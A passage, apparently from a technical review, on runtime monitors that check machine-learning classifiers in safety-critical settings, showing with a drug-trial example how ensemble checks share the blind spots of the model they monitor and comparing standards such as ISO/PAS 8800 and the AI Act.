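Miao and colleagues recognise that a system can avoid mistakes by always braking, so they want corrections to interfere with normal driving as little as possible. Every such monitor has this problem, so its coverage means little without the number of correct outputs it rejects.

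### How a monitor inherits the classifier's blind spots

In SPROUT's adjudicator for labelled tables, comparisons with other classifiers accounted for about 87% of the measures' total importance. In the sample code from Khokhar and colleagues, those other classifiers learn from the same training data as the classifier they check. They may all make the same mistake about a kind of case missing from that data, though they can disagree about a difficult case within it.

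The trial of two drugs shows how this happens. Suppose the three observed groups are the same size, and several checks of the kinds that SPROUT uses learn from them. The additive model predicts that a patient who takes both drugs will recover, and the checks examine that prediction:

| Model or check | Result for a patient who takes both drugs |
|---|---|
| Additive model | 99.86% chance of recovery |
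| Naive Bayes, which treats the drugs as separate pieces of evidence | 98% |
| Decision tree | 90% |
| Most similar patients in the trial | All took one drug, and the model predicts recovery for all of them |
| Truth | 10% |

All the checks support the wrong prediction, including naive Bayes and the decision tree, which belong to different model families from the additive model. Using a different family is therefore not enough to catch the error. If the monitor is another additive model trained on the same patients, it will reproduce the 99.86%.

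A check for drug combinations that never occurred in the trial would catch this patient. But 20 drugs have more than a million possible combinations, and most would be missing from the data. Many of those might be harmless, so the monitor would reject many correct predictions. A pharmacologist could narrow the list by using knowledge from outside the trial about which drugs interact.

### Three recommendations for safety-critical use

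Jiménez and colleagues recommend that developers assess bias separately, treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, and use several methods, because each method captures different parts of the uncertainty.

The standards already reflect much of the recommendation on bias, in different terms. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test the system against its safety requirements and report where it falls short. In Hawkins's example, the developers also asked experts which conditions would be hardest, and added images that combined fog, low light and partly hidden signs.

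The recommendation about lower bounds has no counterpart in the AI Act, the FDA's draft or the requirements that Hawkins lists. Following it would change how developers use an ensemble in a safety case. They would treat strong disagreement between the networks as a reason to reject an output, but they would not treat close agreement as proof that the output is right.

The standards and the AI Act partly support using several methods. ISO's draft annex has sections on redundant designs and on monitoring several scores, and the AI Act mentions technical redundancy as one way to make a system robust, but these measures are optional in both.

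Whether another method is worth adding depends on which errors it catches. Zoppi and colleagues combined their decision-tree input check with the minimum probability set on validation data, and rejected an output if either check failed. On the network data, this lowered missed errors for XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, only from 2.4% to 2.1%, while rejections rose from 23% to 33% of all cases. The system rejected about 40 more correct outputs for each additional error it caught. On a dataset of software faults, the same combination lowered missed errors from 3.2% to 1.6% and rejected about seven more correct outputs for each additional error caught.
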